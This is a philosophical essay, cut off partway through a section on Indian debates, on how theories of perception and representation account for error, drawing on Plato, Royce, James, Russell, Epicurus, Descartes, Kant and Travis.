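# How a Perceiver Can Be Wrong: Error as a Test of Theories of Perception and Representation

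## What the possibility of error asks of a theory of perception

The philosophy of perception studies how sight, touch, hearing and the other senses put a mind in contact with the world. Much of it concerns mistakes. Someone who can see how things are can also look and get them wrong, so a theory that explains how perception succeeds must also allow for its failure. Philosophers since Plato have used this requirement to test theories of perception, and some very natural theories have done badly.

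A white wall under a yellow lamp looks yellow. (The example goes back to the philosopher A. D. Smith, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) also uses it.) A visitor who knows nothing about the lamp will look at the wall and believe, falsely, that it is yellow. The visitor's belief is about the wall, but it is harder to say what the visitor was aware of on looking. If it was the wall, then the yellow needs explaining, because the wall is white. If it was something yellow, then it was not the wall, or not only the wall, and it is no longer obvious why the visitor's mistake is about the wall.

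### Kinds of error

The wall is a case of illusion, in which someone perceives a real thing but it appears different from how it is. In a hallucination, as philosophers use the word, someone has an experience that seems just like perceiving a thing but perceives no such thing. The encyclopedia's example is seeming to see a snow-covered churchyard when no churchyard is there. Philosophers need such an experience only to be possible, so their use of the word differs from its use for the effects of drugs or illness, and from its looser use for false output from AI systems. An experience is veridical when someone perceives a thing and it appears as it is.

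People also misjudge things that they see accurately. In his chapter *More about Error*, the philosopher Robert Cummins describes a zoologist who knows voles well but occasionally mistakes one for a mouse. The animal's size, colour and shape may all appear exactly as they are, and the zoologist goes wrong only in classifying it. Illusion can also occur without misjudgement. The person who screwed in the yellow bulb sees a yellow-looking wall but still believes that it is white. Strictly, perceptual error is taking the world to be some way that it is not because of what one seems to perceive, so the visitor makes a perceptual error and the person who screwed in the bulb does not.

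Philosophers disagree about whether the experience is mistaken in an illusion, or only the belief. In *Appearance and Illusion*, Genone discusses a red tomato that looks orange in yellow light. Representationalists hold that the experience is in error because it represents the tomato as orange. Genone argues instead that the orange look is a property the tomato really has in that light. On this view, the perceiver is aware of that property and makes an error only if they go on to judge that the tomato is orange. Both sides can agree on which cases count as illusions.

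A different kind of mistake is about where information came from. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes a classic experiment in which the psychologist Perky asked people to describe objects while showing them dimly lit pictures of those objects. They reported the pictures as their own mental imagery. Their descriptions could be right about every visible detail even though they did not realize they were seeing a picture.

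People can also mistake what they imagine for something they perceive. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, people trying to detect a barely visible stimulus were more likely to report it when they were imagining that same stimulus. Follow-up experiments ruled out expectation as the cause and found that the effect was specific to the imagined stimulus. Participants in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* also rated how sure they were, and they did not seem to notice that imagery was inflating the evidence. If they had noticed, they should have become less confident in their "present" answers. They did not, and in one of the two experiments they became more confident.

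Part of the explanation may be that imagery relies on much the same neural machinery as perception, as *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* notes. Memory raises a similar difficulty because, on the framework in *Monitoring what is real*, memories carry no label of their origin. People infer the origin from other features, so someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may credit it to the radio. Psychologists call distinguishing what was perceived from what the mind generated reality monitoring. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) treat the need for it as a drawback of being able to imagine, since a mind that can simulate a scene in order to plan can also mistake the simulation for the scene. The hallucinations that philosophers discuss involve this sort of mistake when they deceive someone,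 and on the face of it so does an AI model's confident description of a picture that nobody gave it.

### What a theory has to supply

Error is more than ignorance. In *Error and Truth*, Royce observes that people cannot be wrong about facts they have no idea of, just as he cannot, when giving a speech, make grammatical blunders he has never heard of. Someone who has never heard of the room with the yellow lamp has no false belief about its wall. To be wrong about the wall, a person must be in some state that concerns the wall and presents it as being a certain way.

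Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, makes this precise with a chess program. The program stores each board position as a table of which piece stands on which square. In an endgame, it looks a few moves ahead and needs a table of the position those moves would produce. Instead, it builds a table of a different position, which happens to be stalemate, so it rejects a move that would not have led to that stalemate.

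Taken by itself, there is nothing wrong with the table. It is a perfectly accurate table of the other position. It counts as an error because of its job at that point in the computation, which is to stand for the position after the moves. Cummins calls that position the target and calls what the table actually represents its content. Error is a mismatch between the two, and for a mismatch to be possible a theory has to supply three things:

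1. A target, which is what the state is about whether it gets it right or wrong.
2. A content, which is how the state represents the target as being, and which the target can fail to match.
3. Some way of fixing the target that does not guarantee the match.

Theories tend to miss the last of these requirements. If a table were always about whichever position it fitted, the chess program would have an accurate table of the stalemate, and no error. Cummins writes, "Error lives in the gap between target and content", and the gap exists only if each can vary without the other. Likewise, there is doubtless a yellow wall somewhere that looks just as this one does under the lamp, but that does not give the visitor a true belief about that other wall. Theories on which a state means whatever causes it have trouble meeting this requirement, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem.

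Cummins proposes that function fixes the target. A simple visual system, for example, might have the function of representing the layout of the surroundings, in which case its target is the actual current layout. On this view, a hallucination of a churchyard can be an error even though there is no churchyard for it to be about, because it misrepresents the space in front of the perceiver. One can accept the three requirements without accepting this proposal.

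*More about Error* offers two refinements that matter for perception. First, the match between content and target usually comes in degrees, so seeing a white wall as cream is a smaller error than seeing it as lemon. Second, Cummins distinguishes forced errors, where the perceiver has no way to represent the target correctly, from unforced ones. Illusions are mostly unforced. The moon looks enlarged near the horizon, although the visual system can represent a smaller moon. The visitor can likewise see a wall as white, and does in most rooms, so a lack of suitable representations does not explain the mistake.

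These requirements apply to whichever state is supposed to be mistaken. If perception never errs, as Genone holds, then only the judgement needs a content that could be false.

### Too close and too loose

Around 1910, a group of American philosophers called the new realists tried to revive the idea that we perceive the world directly. In *The New Realism and the Old*, Montague (1912), a member of the group, described the earlier history of the subject largely as a series of reactions to error.

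The starting point was a form of monistic realism, the view that we directly perceive mind-independent things, or parts of them, with no mental item in between. Montague described the common-sense version, on which things are just what they seem and consciousness resembles a light shining out through the sense organs. He remarked that nobody would have challenged this version in a world without error. But if things are just what they seem, a wall that seems yellow is yellow, and the visitor has made no mistake, so the theory leaves no room for perceptual error.

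The English realist T. P. Nunn accepted a consequence of this kind. According to Passmore's *A Hundred Years of Philosophy*, Nunn held that a buttercup really has every shade of yellow that it shows in different lights. By the same reasoning, the wall has both the yellow it shows under the lamp and the white it shows in daylight. Passmore notes that this view gives up the ordinary conception of a material thing. Spinoza, as Royce reads him, proposed a more abstract form of close tie, in which ideas agree with things by nature and error is only a lack of ideas. The point about ignorance counts against this view, because the visitor does not simply lack the idea of a white wall but has a definite and false idea of a yellow one.

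Representative realism, which Montague called dualistic realism and traced to Descartes and Locke, holds that we perceive mind-independent things by way of mental items that stand for them. This easily explains why a white wall can look yellow, since the yellow belongs to the mental item, which is a poor likeness of the wall. Montague granted that the theory "fully accounts for error and illusion" but complained that it seemed to account for nothing else. If the mind perceives only its own ideas, it has to infer the world outside. But it can build that world only out of what it has experienced, so the inference yields only new combinations of mental pictures. The theory therefore connects perception to its object too loosely, because nothing makes the yellow content a picture of *this wall*.

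Montague was attacking a strong version, on which people perceive only ideas. A representative realist can answer that people do perceive the wall, by means of the picture. Much of the dispute is about whether perceiving the wall by means of a picture really counts as perceiving the wall.

Idealists concluded instead that ordinary objects are themselves mental, so that a wall is an idea or a collection of actual and possible experiences, with no mind-independent wall behind them. They pressed the test from error hardest. In *The Place of Illusory Experience in a Realistic World*, Holt reports their repeated challenge that illusion and hallucination can have no place in a universe where everything is real and non-mental. Passmore says that many realist theories have failed at the task of telling reality from illusion. But idealists face the test too. If the wall were only the way it looks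 to the visitor at that moment, it could not look other than it is. An idealist does better to treat the wall as the whole collection of experiences, since one yellow look can then conflict with the rest.

Present-day naive realism claims less than the view Montague described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), its defenders hold that when someone perceives the world, the mind-independent objects perceived are constituents of the experience. On this view, a veridical experience of a white wall is a relation with the wall as one of its terms. The thesis is about perceiving things as they are, so it leaves open what happens when the wall is seen under the lamp.

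### Error and scepticism

Explaining how a perceiver can be wrong is easy to confuse with answering the sceptic, who asks how anyone knows that they are not in error now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* reconstructs the sceptic's argument, which starts from the claim that only appearances are ever directly present to the mind. Beliefs about the world would then need a good reason to think that appearances are veridical, and any such reason seems to depend on further perception. The sceptic concludes that perceptual beliefs lack justification.

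The sceptic assumes that people *can* be wrong and asks for an assurance that they are not. The test from error requires a theory of perception to explain how they can be wrong. Crane (2005), in *What is the problem of perception?*, separates the two issues by asking whether any philosophical problem would remain if philosophers had settled how perception gives reasons for belief. He thinks one would. Suppose that knowledge is true belief acquired by a reliable method. A visitor with good eyes then knows the colours of most walls, which provides some sort of reply to the sceptic, but we still lack an explanation of what seeing a wall consists in, or what happens when a white wall looks yellow. A complete theory of illusion, in turn, would not tell the visitor whether a lamp is making the wall look yellow.

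The two problems do both involve the claim that only appearances are directly present to the perceiver. Philosophers have often adopted this claim to explain error, and it lets the sceptic question whether we can know anything beyond appearances.

### What failing the test shows

It is tempting to think that the mere existence of illusion or hallucination refutes direct contact with the world. Crane shows why it does not. He sets out four assumptions:

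- The only things people perceive are mind-independent.
- The nature of a perceptual experience depends partly on the object perceived.
- A hallucination could be indistinguishable, for its subject, from a genuine perception.
- Experiences that are indistinguishable for their subject are of the same specific psychological kind.

According to the second assumption, when someone sees a real churchyard, the churchyard is part of what makes the experience what it is. This can't be true of a matching hallucination, because no churchyard is being seen. The two experiences therefore differ in nature, which contradicts the fourth assumption, that they have the same nature. Without the fourth assumption there is no contradiction, and the argument shows only that something can seem like perception without being perception. The traditional argument from illusion likewise needs a step that extends a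 conclusion about illusions to accurate perception.

Disjunctivists reject that step. They hold that genuine perception and hallucination differ mentally in some significant respect, and that a subject's inability to tell them apart reflects the limits of introspection. This view preserves direct contact with the world in genuine perception, but disjunctivists must still explain hallucination.

A theory fails the test outright only if it leaves no room for error in any state, whether experience or judgement. Even that would not make it incoherent. Royce imagines a being who adds infallibly, who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and that its denial is false, but who has no idea what it would be like to make a mistake. A theory of perception that leaves no room for error might be true of a comparable perceiver, but it is false of people, who do mistake white walls for yellow ones. Its defender can still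 try to repair it, perhaps by adding an account of judgement or restricting it to veridical experience, and the question is then what the theory loses as a result. Montague proposed to amend common-sense realism in this spirit, and he rejected the picture theory even though it already explained error.

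## How a mistake can be about the thing it gets wrong

Any such repair relies on the familiar fact that a belief can be about a thing and still be false of it. Plato found this puzzling, and philosophers were still discussing the difficulties with his attempts to explain it in the twentieth century.

### Plato's puzzle

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold Fowler, 1921), Socrates and the young Theaetetus try to define knowledge. Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates replies that he has often been perplexed about how anyone can have a false opinion.

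His puzzle starts from the claim that a person either knows a thing or does not. (He sets aside learning and forgetting, which fall in between.) Suppose someone takes one thing for another. If he knows both, he can hardly confuse them, because he would then be ignorant of things he knows. If he knows neither, he can't confuse them either, just as a man who knows neither Socrates nor Theaetetus will not get the idea that Socrates is Theaetetus. Nor can he take a thing he knows for a thing he doesn't know, or the reverse. These are all the possible cases, so false opinion seems impossible.

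Socrates then considers whether a false opinion is an opinion about what is not, and tests the idea by comparing thought with the senses. A person who sees must see some one thing, and that thing must exist. The same is true of hearing and touch. By the same reasoning, a person who has an opinion must have an opinion of something that exists. An opinion of what is not would be an opinion of nothing, and so would not be an opinion at all. This argument depends on the comparison with the senses. If thinking of a thing is like touching it, a person either makes contact with it or fails to, and cannot touch it falsely.

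A third suggestion is that a mistaken person takes one existing thing for another. Socrates objects that thinking is a silent conversation with oneself, and nobody, sane or insane, tells himself that an ox must be a horse. But this describes the mistake as an onlooker would. Someone who mistakes a distant ox for a horse tells himself "that is a horse", without using the word "ox". To use this reply, Plato needs to explain how the person can have the ox in mind without thinking of it as an ox.

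### The wax tablet and the aviary

To explain how someone can mistake one thing for another, Plato has Socrates imagine a block of wax in each soul. People stamp what they perceive or think on the wax, as they would with a signet ring, and they remember and know a thing for as long as its imprint lasts. In Socrates' example, he has imprints of both Theaetetus and his teacher Theodorus. He sees the two men indistinctly from far off and, in his hurry to fit each sight to its imprint, matches each man to the other's. Socrates compares the mistake to putting shoes on the wrong feet and to a bad archer's shot.

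This avoids the original puzzle. Socrates can know Theodorus and still take him for Theaetetus, because he has Theodorus in mind in two ways, as a figure in the distance and as a man he remembers. In Cummins's terms, sight supplies the target and the imprint supplies the content. The image also explains why some people make more mistakes than others. Imprints blur in soft wax, are shallow in hard wax, and crowd on top of one another in a small soul.

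The tablet is much better at explaining misidentification than illusion, though. To the visitor in the lamplit room, the wall does look yellow, and the visitor matches that look with the imprint of yellow, so the mistake does not come from choosing the wrong imprint. Socrates mentions that sight can go wrong as it does with a mirror, which turns right into left, but he does not develop the idea.

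His own objection comes from arithmetic. People who add five and seven in their heads sometimes get eleven. They are not looking at five men and seven men, so they have no perception to match to the wrong imprint in the wax. They are mistaking one number they know, twelve, for another they know, eleven, which the puzzle was supposed to have shown is impossible.

Plato then tries another image, in which Socrates compares the mind to an aviary. A man can possess knowledge without having it to hand, just as he can own a cloak without wearing it. Learning something is like putting a bird in the aviary, and using what one has learned is like catching that bird again. A person hunting for one number may catch another, "a ringdove, as it were, instead of a pigeon". He still possesses the knowledge he was after, so his mistake does not require him to both know and not know the same thing.

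The aviary explains how someone can know the answer and fail to produce it, but not why he accepts the wrong one. The bird in his hand is a piece of knowledge, and Socrates finds it absurd that having knowledge of a thing should make anyone ignorant of it. Theaetetus suggests that there are also birds of ignorance among the others. But someone who catches one of those believes he has caught knowledge, so Socrates can ask again whether he knew both birds, neither, or only one. Adding a second aviary, stocked with knowledge of the birds in the first, would raise the same question again. Socrates concludes that they should have worked out what knowledge is before asking about false opinion.

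The aviary has nothing like the figure in the distance. It contains only birds, and nothing about the bird in the hand makes it the wrong one. In the arithmetical example, the question plays the role of the distant figure. "What is five and seven?" picks out the number twelve without presenting it as twelve, much as a glimpse picks out Theodorus without presenting him as Theodorus. Someone who answers "eleven" is wrong about the number that the question picks out. Socrates does not consider this, because he treats a number in thought as something a person either has hold of or does not.

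### Royce's argument from error

Josiah Royce, who taught at Harvard and became the leading American defender of idealism, thought that philosophers had neglected this passage. He took up the problem in "The Possibility of Error", a chapter of Royce's *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885). He wanted a truth that even a thorough sceptic could not doubt, and he settled on the existence of error. Anyone who denies that there are errors has to hold that people who believe in them are mistaken. Royce then asked what the world must be like for error to be possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

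1. A judgement is an error only if it disagrees with its own object, the one that the thinker intends. If someone describes the penholder in this room, a different penholder in the next room cannot make the description false.
2. To intend an object, the thinker must have it in mind.
3. A judgement on its own therefore has as its object only what the thinker has in mind, and a sincere judgement agrees with that.
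4. But some judgements are errors.
5. So those judgements are not on their own. They belong to a wider thought that contains both the judgement and its complete object.

The natural reply is that a thinker can know an object well enough to mean it but not well enough to get it right. Royce agreed that this must be what happens, but thought it only restated the problem. A marksman can miss because choosing a mark and hitting it are different acts, but in judgement choosing the object and knowing it "seem inseparable".

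His best-known example begins from a joke that six people take part in every conversation between two. When John talks to Thomas, the six are the real John, the real Thomas, each man's idea of himself, and each man's idea of the other. Suppose John judges that Thomas is angry. John has his own idea of Thomas in mind, and he can't be wrong about that idea, because it is just as he conceives it. On the ordinary view, the real Thomas is never in John's mind, so John can't be wrong about him either, even though people are often wrong about each other.

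A spectator who could see both the real Thomas and John's idea of him would notice that they differ. But Royce argued that if John, Thomas and the spectator were separate beings, this difference would not be John's mistake, because John would never have meant the real Thomas. He therefore proposed that John and Thomas are both parts of the spectator's thought, which completes what John only partly intends. His model was a single mind in which a person sees red, judges that it is red, and considers and rejects the judgement that it is blue. The colour and both judgements are present together, so it is clear what the false judgement is false of.

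Royce applied the same argument to predictions. By the time an event shows that a prediction was wrong, the expectation is gone, so he thought that something must make the earlier expectation and the later experience concern the same moment. He concluded that all of time is present to the inclusive thought. He also argued that this thought must be infinite, because people could make endlessly many mistakes about a single snowflake, each of them false before anyone makes it, and that it must be a single thought, because people can be wrong about how any object is related to any other.

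Royce's friend and colleague William James took the argument seriously. In a letter of 1887, quoted by Conant (2006) in *The James/Royce Dispute and the Development of James's "Solution"*, he wrote, "I frankly confess that I am unable to overthrow it". Six years later he still meant to make one final attempt at it.

### Doing without the infinite mind

It is not clear that the inclusive thought would help. If John's judgement, as he makes it, already picks out Thomas, then Thomas's being calm is enough to make it false, and nobody needs to compare the two. If it does not pick him out, a wider mind can only assign Thomas to it, and John is no more mistaken than before. Royce saw this problem, since he wrote that a fair judge must give the judgement "the object that it already had without him". His answer was that John's thought is literally a fragment of the wider one, so John himself intends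 what the wider thought intends, even if he is not aware of it. This is a strong claim to accept in order to explain something as ordinary as being wrong about a friend's mood, and it is worth accepting only if no more modest explanation works.

A more modest proposal is that an error needs only a *possible* judge, someone who would notice the mistake if he made the comparison. Royce replied that a mere possibility explains nothing unless something actual underlies it. He compared the proposal to the case of a man wandering in a wood who says he may have lost his way. When asked where he is going, the man has no idea, but he thinks someone wiser might be able to find out.

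James answered the point about possibility in a memorandum of 1899, which Vrabeľ (2016) discusses in *Bitva o absolutní* ("The Battle of the Absolute"). An egg is a possible chicken, but nothing requires that chicken to exist already in an absolute mind. The only actual thing behind the possibility is the egg. Likewise, all that lies behind a possible judge's verdict on John might be John, Thomas and some relation between them. The objection is good, but James still has to explain what the relation is.

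Realists must also explain how a mistaken belief can be about its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* (2004) gives the example of someone who thinks their keys are on the table when the keys are in their pocket. A realist can say that the location of the keys makes the belief false, independently of any mind. Royce replied in later work that if objects are completely independent of ideas, nothing can connect the two. Hudgins's *Royce and Perry on Realism and Idealism* (1999) explains that, on Royce's view, even a causal connection would be a third fact, external to both the idea and the object.

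Charles Peirce, another founder of American pragmatism, had already suggested how to bridge it. In an 1885 review of Royce's book that he never managed to publish, he objected that Royce expected a general description to single out what a person is talking about. Pratt (2010), in *All Our Puzzles will Disappear*, illustrates the problem with someone who looks across a desert and says that the car on the horizon is an old Pontiac. If there are a dozen cars, the description "the car on the horizon" does not settle which one the speaker means. If the speaker adds details until only one car fits, and the details include its being a Pontiac, the claim can no longer be false. Peirce held that what he called an index, rather than a description, designates the subject of a statement. An index works "like a pointing finger" and attributes no characteristics to the thing. People can point at a car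 and be wrong about its make, age and colour. If that is right, choosing an object and knowing it are different acts after all, as they are for the marksman.

James's own later answer was practical. When he thought about Memorial Hall, a Harvard building ten minutes' walk from his library, he might have only a dim image of it. But if he could walk there and recognise it as the place he had meant, his idea was about that building. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), he argued that philosophers create the puzzle by leaving out such intermediate steps, so that thought can cross the gap between idea and object only by a leap. On this account, John's idea is about Thomas because it leads him to Thomas's door and guides how he treats the man who opens it. If Thomas turns out to be calm, John was wrong about him.

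Later theories of reference rely more on causal history. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke imagined a speaker whose only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt really produced the proof. If "Gödel" meant whoever proved it, the speaker would be talking about Schmidt and would be right. Kripke thought it obvious that the speaker is talking about Gödel and is wrong. On his account, the name refers to Gödel because it reached the speaker through a chain of people that goes back to him.

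Royce had considered a causal link and denied that it would help. In another of his examples, two men spend their whole lives in separate closed rooms, and a lantern device projects pictures from each room onto the wall of the other. The first man studies his pictures, predicts how they will change, and supposes that they represent another room. Royce insisted that the first man can't make mistakes about the second man's room, because he never thinks of that room, only of the pictures and his own interpretation of them. Royce treated the second room like an exact duplicate of our world in distant space, which would have no bearing on whether our judgements are true.

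The two cases seem importantly different. Nothing connects our judgements with the distant duplicate, whereas the second man's room produces the pictures, and the first man takes them to be pictures *of* a room. That seems to be enough for him to be thinking of the room they come from. If he decides that it contains a chair and it doesn't, he is mistaken about the second man's room.

But the pictures have many causes, including the lantern, and the prisoner is not thinking about the lantern. A defender of the causal reply has to explain why the prisoner's thought is about one cause and not another, which causal theories of content try to do. James's practical link has a similar weakness. A person can set out for Memorial Hall and arrive, satisfied, at the wrong building, so an idea is not always about the place it leads to.

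Two of Royce's demands therefore still hold without his infinite mind. The judgement must already have its target when the thinker makes it, and a spectator can't supply one afterwards. Something other than how things seem to the thinker must also determine whether the judgement is right. James accepted this second demand. "Truth supposes a standard outside of the thinker to which he must conform," he wrote, a passage that Conant calls virtually a paraphrase of Royce. Royce later moved some way towards his critics. By 1913, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had replaced the single absolute knower with an infinite community of minds that interpret one another, although he remained an idealist. In *Error and Truth*, he also argued that even a purely theoretical error can be defined only by reference to action for an end, which is close to what James had urged.

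### Othello's false belief

A belief can be about something and still represent it as being some way that it is not. Bertrand Russell found this hard to explain. In *Truth and Falsehood* (1912), a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, he required any theory of truth to "admit of its opposite, falsehood". He complained that many philosophers had constructed theories on which all our thinking ought to have been true, and had then struggled to find a place for falsehood. He added that a world of mere matter would contain no truths or falsehoods, because these are properties of beliefs and statements, but that what makes a belief true or false lies outside it. For example, the belief that Charles I died in his bed is false because he was beheaded in 1649, however vividly someone believes it.

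Russell held that acquaintance, his term for direct awareness of a thing, cannot be mistaken. A person either has it or lacks it. In this respect it is much like seeing and touching as Socrates described them. Russell's answer to Socrates was that belief must work differently.

Russell's example was Othello, who believes falsely that Desdemona loves Cassio. If this belief were a relation between Othello and a single object, Desdemona's love for Cassio, that object would have to exist, and the belief would be true. If its object were instead *that Desdemona loves Cassio*, which exists whether or not she loves him, the world would contain falsehoods that do not depend on any mind. Russell admitted that logic could not refute this second view, but he wanted to avoid it if he could.

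Russell proposed that believing relates a mind to several things at once. Some relations need more than two terms. Being between, for example, needs three, as when York is between London and Edinburgh. Othello's believing joins four terms: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. It also puts them in an order, which is how the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio differs from the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona. Othello's belief is true if loving unites Desdemona and Cassio in that order, and false if it does not. Believing is the relation that holds the four terms together, and loving is only one of the terms, "a brick in the structure, not the cement".

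This multiple relation theory answers Socrates's argument that a false opinion would be an opinion of nothing. Othello can think about Desdemona, Cassio and loving, even though Desdemona does not love Cassio. But Russell assumed that Othello's mind can reach Desdemona, and Royce had questioned that assumption in the case of John and Thomas. Elsewhere in the book Russell held that people know one another only by description, so on his own principles Desdemona herself could not strictly be one of the terms.

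Ludwig Wittgenstein, then Russell's student at Cambridge, raised a different objection in 1913. If loving is just another object alongside Desdemona and Cassio, the theory allows a mind to be related in the same way to objects that do not combine into anything. His example was "this table penholders the book", which nobody can judge, truly or falsely, because it is nonsense. Wittgenstein held that a correct account of judgement must show why it is impossible to judge nonsense, and he repeated the point in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921).

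Russell could have added a rule that one of the objects must be a relation of a kind that can hold between the others. But Wittgenstein thought that if Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, it should follow without any extra premise that either she does or she does not. The rule would also leave the underlying difficulty in place, because a list of suitable objects, such as "Desdemona, loving, Cassio", makes no claim about them. For Othello to be wrong, he must think of Desdemona as *loving* Cassio, and it is hard to see how he does so if loving is only one more object in his belief. Russell abandoned the long manuscript on knowledge that he was writing in 1913, and by 1918 he accepted that a belief's verb is not just another of its objects.

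The same difficulty arises for perception. The visitor to the lamplit room takes the wall to *be* yellow. Being aware of the wall and of the colour yellow is not enough for this mistake, since someone could be aware of both without making any mistake. If the senses only put people in touch with things and qualities, taking the wall to be yellow must involve something more than the senses.

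## Theories that place error in judgement and not in the senses

Judgement is a natural candidate for this further element. On this view the visitor's eyes work well, and the visitor makes a mistake only in judging that the wall is yellow. Sight can then be the plain contact with things that Socrates compared to touching, and falsehood belongs to a part of the mind that can combine things wrongly.

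Philosophers have meant different things by saying that the senses never go wrong. Epicurus held that every sensory impression is true, so he has to say what the impressions are true of. For Kant, what the senses supply contains no claims, so none of it can be false. He has to explain how it can still lead people to one false belief rather than another.

### Epicurus and the tower

A square tower often looks round from a distance. Epicurus, who founded a school in Athens around 306 BC, held that this appearance is true. Long and Sedley reconstruct his reasoning in *The Hellenistic philosophers*, largely from later reports.

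Epicurus argued that all sensations are true. If all of them were false, nobody could have learned what truth is, and nobody could trust their eyes enough to avoid a cliff. If only some were false, there would have to be a way to tell which. But one look at a tower has no more authority than another. Hearing cannot correct sight, because sight registers colours and hearing registers sounds. Reason cannot correct it either, because Epicurus thought that everything in reason comes from the senses. A sceptic could agree that no sensation can be corrected and conclude that people should trust none of them, but Epicurus believed that he had already ruled this out.

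Epicurus used his physics to explain how both views of the tower could be true. In his account, objects constantly shed thin films of atoms, called images, and people see when these reach their eyes. Over a long distance the air knocks the corners off the tower's images, so they really are small and round when they arrive. Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic who summarised the theory, reports a comparison with a gong. Someone who hears it faintly from far away is not mishearing it, even though it sounds louder close up. Falsehood arises only when opinion adds something to the impression or takes something away.

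Epicurus explained hallucination in the same way. He held that when Orestes, in the Greek myth, seemed to see the Furies, real images of them reached him. His sensation was true, but his mind wrongly took the Furies to be solid bodies.

This account may seem to make truth too easy to achieve, but Long and Sedley defend it by comparing an impression to a photograph. A photograph of Socrates in the distance shows him small and blurred, but nobody would call it false, because it accurately records the light that reached the lens. It is still a photograph of Socrates, not of the light. Likewise, the visitor's impression is of the wall, and it is true because it accurately records what reached the eye from the wall.

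In Cummins's terms, the target is the tower, and the impression does not match it, but Epicurus checks the impression against the images at the eye. Sextus even has the Epicureans say that only a distorted opinion takes the thing seen from nearby and the thing seen from afar to be the same. On that version, the two views are consistent only because they are not views of the same tower.

Epicurus can reply that sensations are evidence about the tower's shape, not judgements of it. Lucretius, who put Epicurus's philosophy into Latin verse, observed that a square tower seen from far away only vaguely resembles a round one seen up close. A careful observer can notice this and walk closer before deciding what shape the tower is. This is a sensible account of how people correct their opinions, but it relies on the eye being as passive as a camera. If the eye distorted the light or added to it,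 we would stop trusting it as a source of evidence.

### Descartes and Kant

By the Fourth of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes has argued that God exists and is not a deceiver, so he has to explain why people, whom God created, make mistakes. He answers that judgement requires two faculties. The intellect only presents ideas, and the will affirms or denies them. The will can assent to anything, including things the intellect does not grasp clearly. People err by assenting in such cases, and they could avoid error by withholding assent from whatever they do not perceive clearly and distinctly.

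On this account, the visitor and the person who screwed in the yellow bulb have the same idea of a yellow wall, but only the visitor assents to it. Unlike Epicurus, Descartes does not need the idea to match anything. An opponent can say that the visitor's idea already misrepresents the wall before the will gets involved, just as a sentence written on a card can be false before anybody believes it and is misled. Descartes made some concessions to this view. In the Third Meditation, he allowed that an idea can be "materially" false, as the idea of cold would be if it presented cold as something positive and cold were only the absence of heat. In the Sixth, he called it a true error of nature that patients with dropsy feel thirsty when drinking will harm them.

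It is also doubtful that people assent in a separate step. The visitor is certainly not aware of deciding anything. Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that having an idea already involves affirming it. On his view, someone who imagined a winged horse, and had no other idea that excluded it, would take the horse to be there. If he is right, the visitor believes the wall is yellow just by seeing it as yellow, and doubting it requires something more.

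Kant (1781) said in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the senses do not err because they do not judge, and that truth, error and illusion are found only in judgement. Holt later made a similar claim about images, which he said assert nothing. Kant also thought that the understanding would not err if it followed only its own laws, so neither faculty produces error by itself. In his view, error arises when sensibility influences the understanding without our noticing. He compared this to a moving body that would continue in a straight line if a second force did not bend its path.

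The comparison leaves open what kind of influence sensibility has on judgement. A gust of wind can push a ball off course without being about the ball. But the look of the wall makes "yellow" seem the right answer about the wall's colour and "blue" the wrong one, as well as disturbing the visitor's thinking. If sensibility makes no claim, it is hard to see why it should make one answer seem right.

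Kant knew that this influence can outlast the error. He remarked that even an astronomer cannot stop the moon from looking larger as it rises, although the astronomer is not deceived. He used the case as a model for certain illusions of reason that persist after philosophers expose them. The astronomer's case fits badly with Kant's claim that illusion exists only in judgement, since the astronomer's judgement is correct.

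### Travis and the silence of the senses

Charles Travis (2004), in *The Silence of the Senses*, defends a modern view related to Kant's. He argues that seeing brings our surroundings into view, and that it is up to us to judge what they are like. Against representationalists, he argues that if an experience represented things, it would have to represent them as being some definite way, and perceivers would have to be able to recognise that way from how things look. He thinks that looks cannot make it recognisable.

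The wall under the lamp looks just like a yellow wall in daylight, but it looks equally like a white wall in yellow light, which is what it is, and like a white wall behind yellow glass. The visitor therefore cannot tell from resemblance which of these the experience represents. People also use "looks" in another way, as in "it looks as if the painters have been". This expresses a single claim, but only because the speaker has inferred it from the evidence, and inference is a matter of judgement.

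Travis can still explain how perception misleads people. A car in the drive usually goes with somebody being at home, so it may mislead a burglar when the house is empty, even though the car does not represent anyone as being at home. In the same way, the yellow look usually goes with yellow walls.

A representationalist can deny that perceivers must be able to tell what an experience represents from how things look. Perhaps the function of the visual system fixes the content, as Cummins thought function fixes the target. Human vision normally compensates for changes in lighting, so a white wall looks white at noon and at dusk. This suggests that the visual system separates the colour of a surface from the colour of the light, and that under the lamp it gets the separation wrong. The experience would then represent the wall as yellow, however many other scenes this one resembles. Travis's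 argument shows that looks alone cannot establish this, but it does not rule it out.

### The shell and the silver

Indian philosophers argued for centuries about a person who sees a piece of mother-of-pearl, takes it for silver and reaches for it. One of the fullest versions of the debate is in the *Nyāyamañjarī* of Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a ninth-century philosopher of the Nyāya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge. His main opponents there are the Prābhākaras, who followed the philosopher Prabhākara and were a branch of Mīmāṃsā, a school devoted to interpreting the Vedic scriptures. As Kataoka explains in *A Critical Edition of the Khyāti Section of the Nyāyamañjarī*, they used their theory of error to defend the claim that every cognition (any episode of awareness) is valid in itself. If no cognition is ever false, what people learn from scripture needs no further check.

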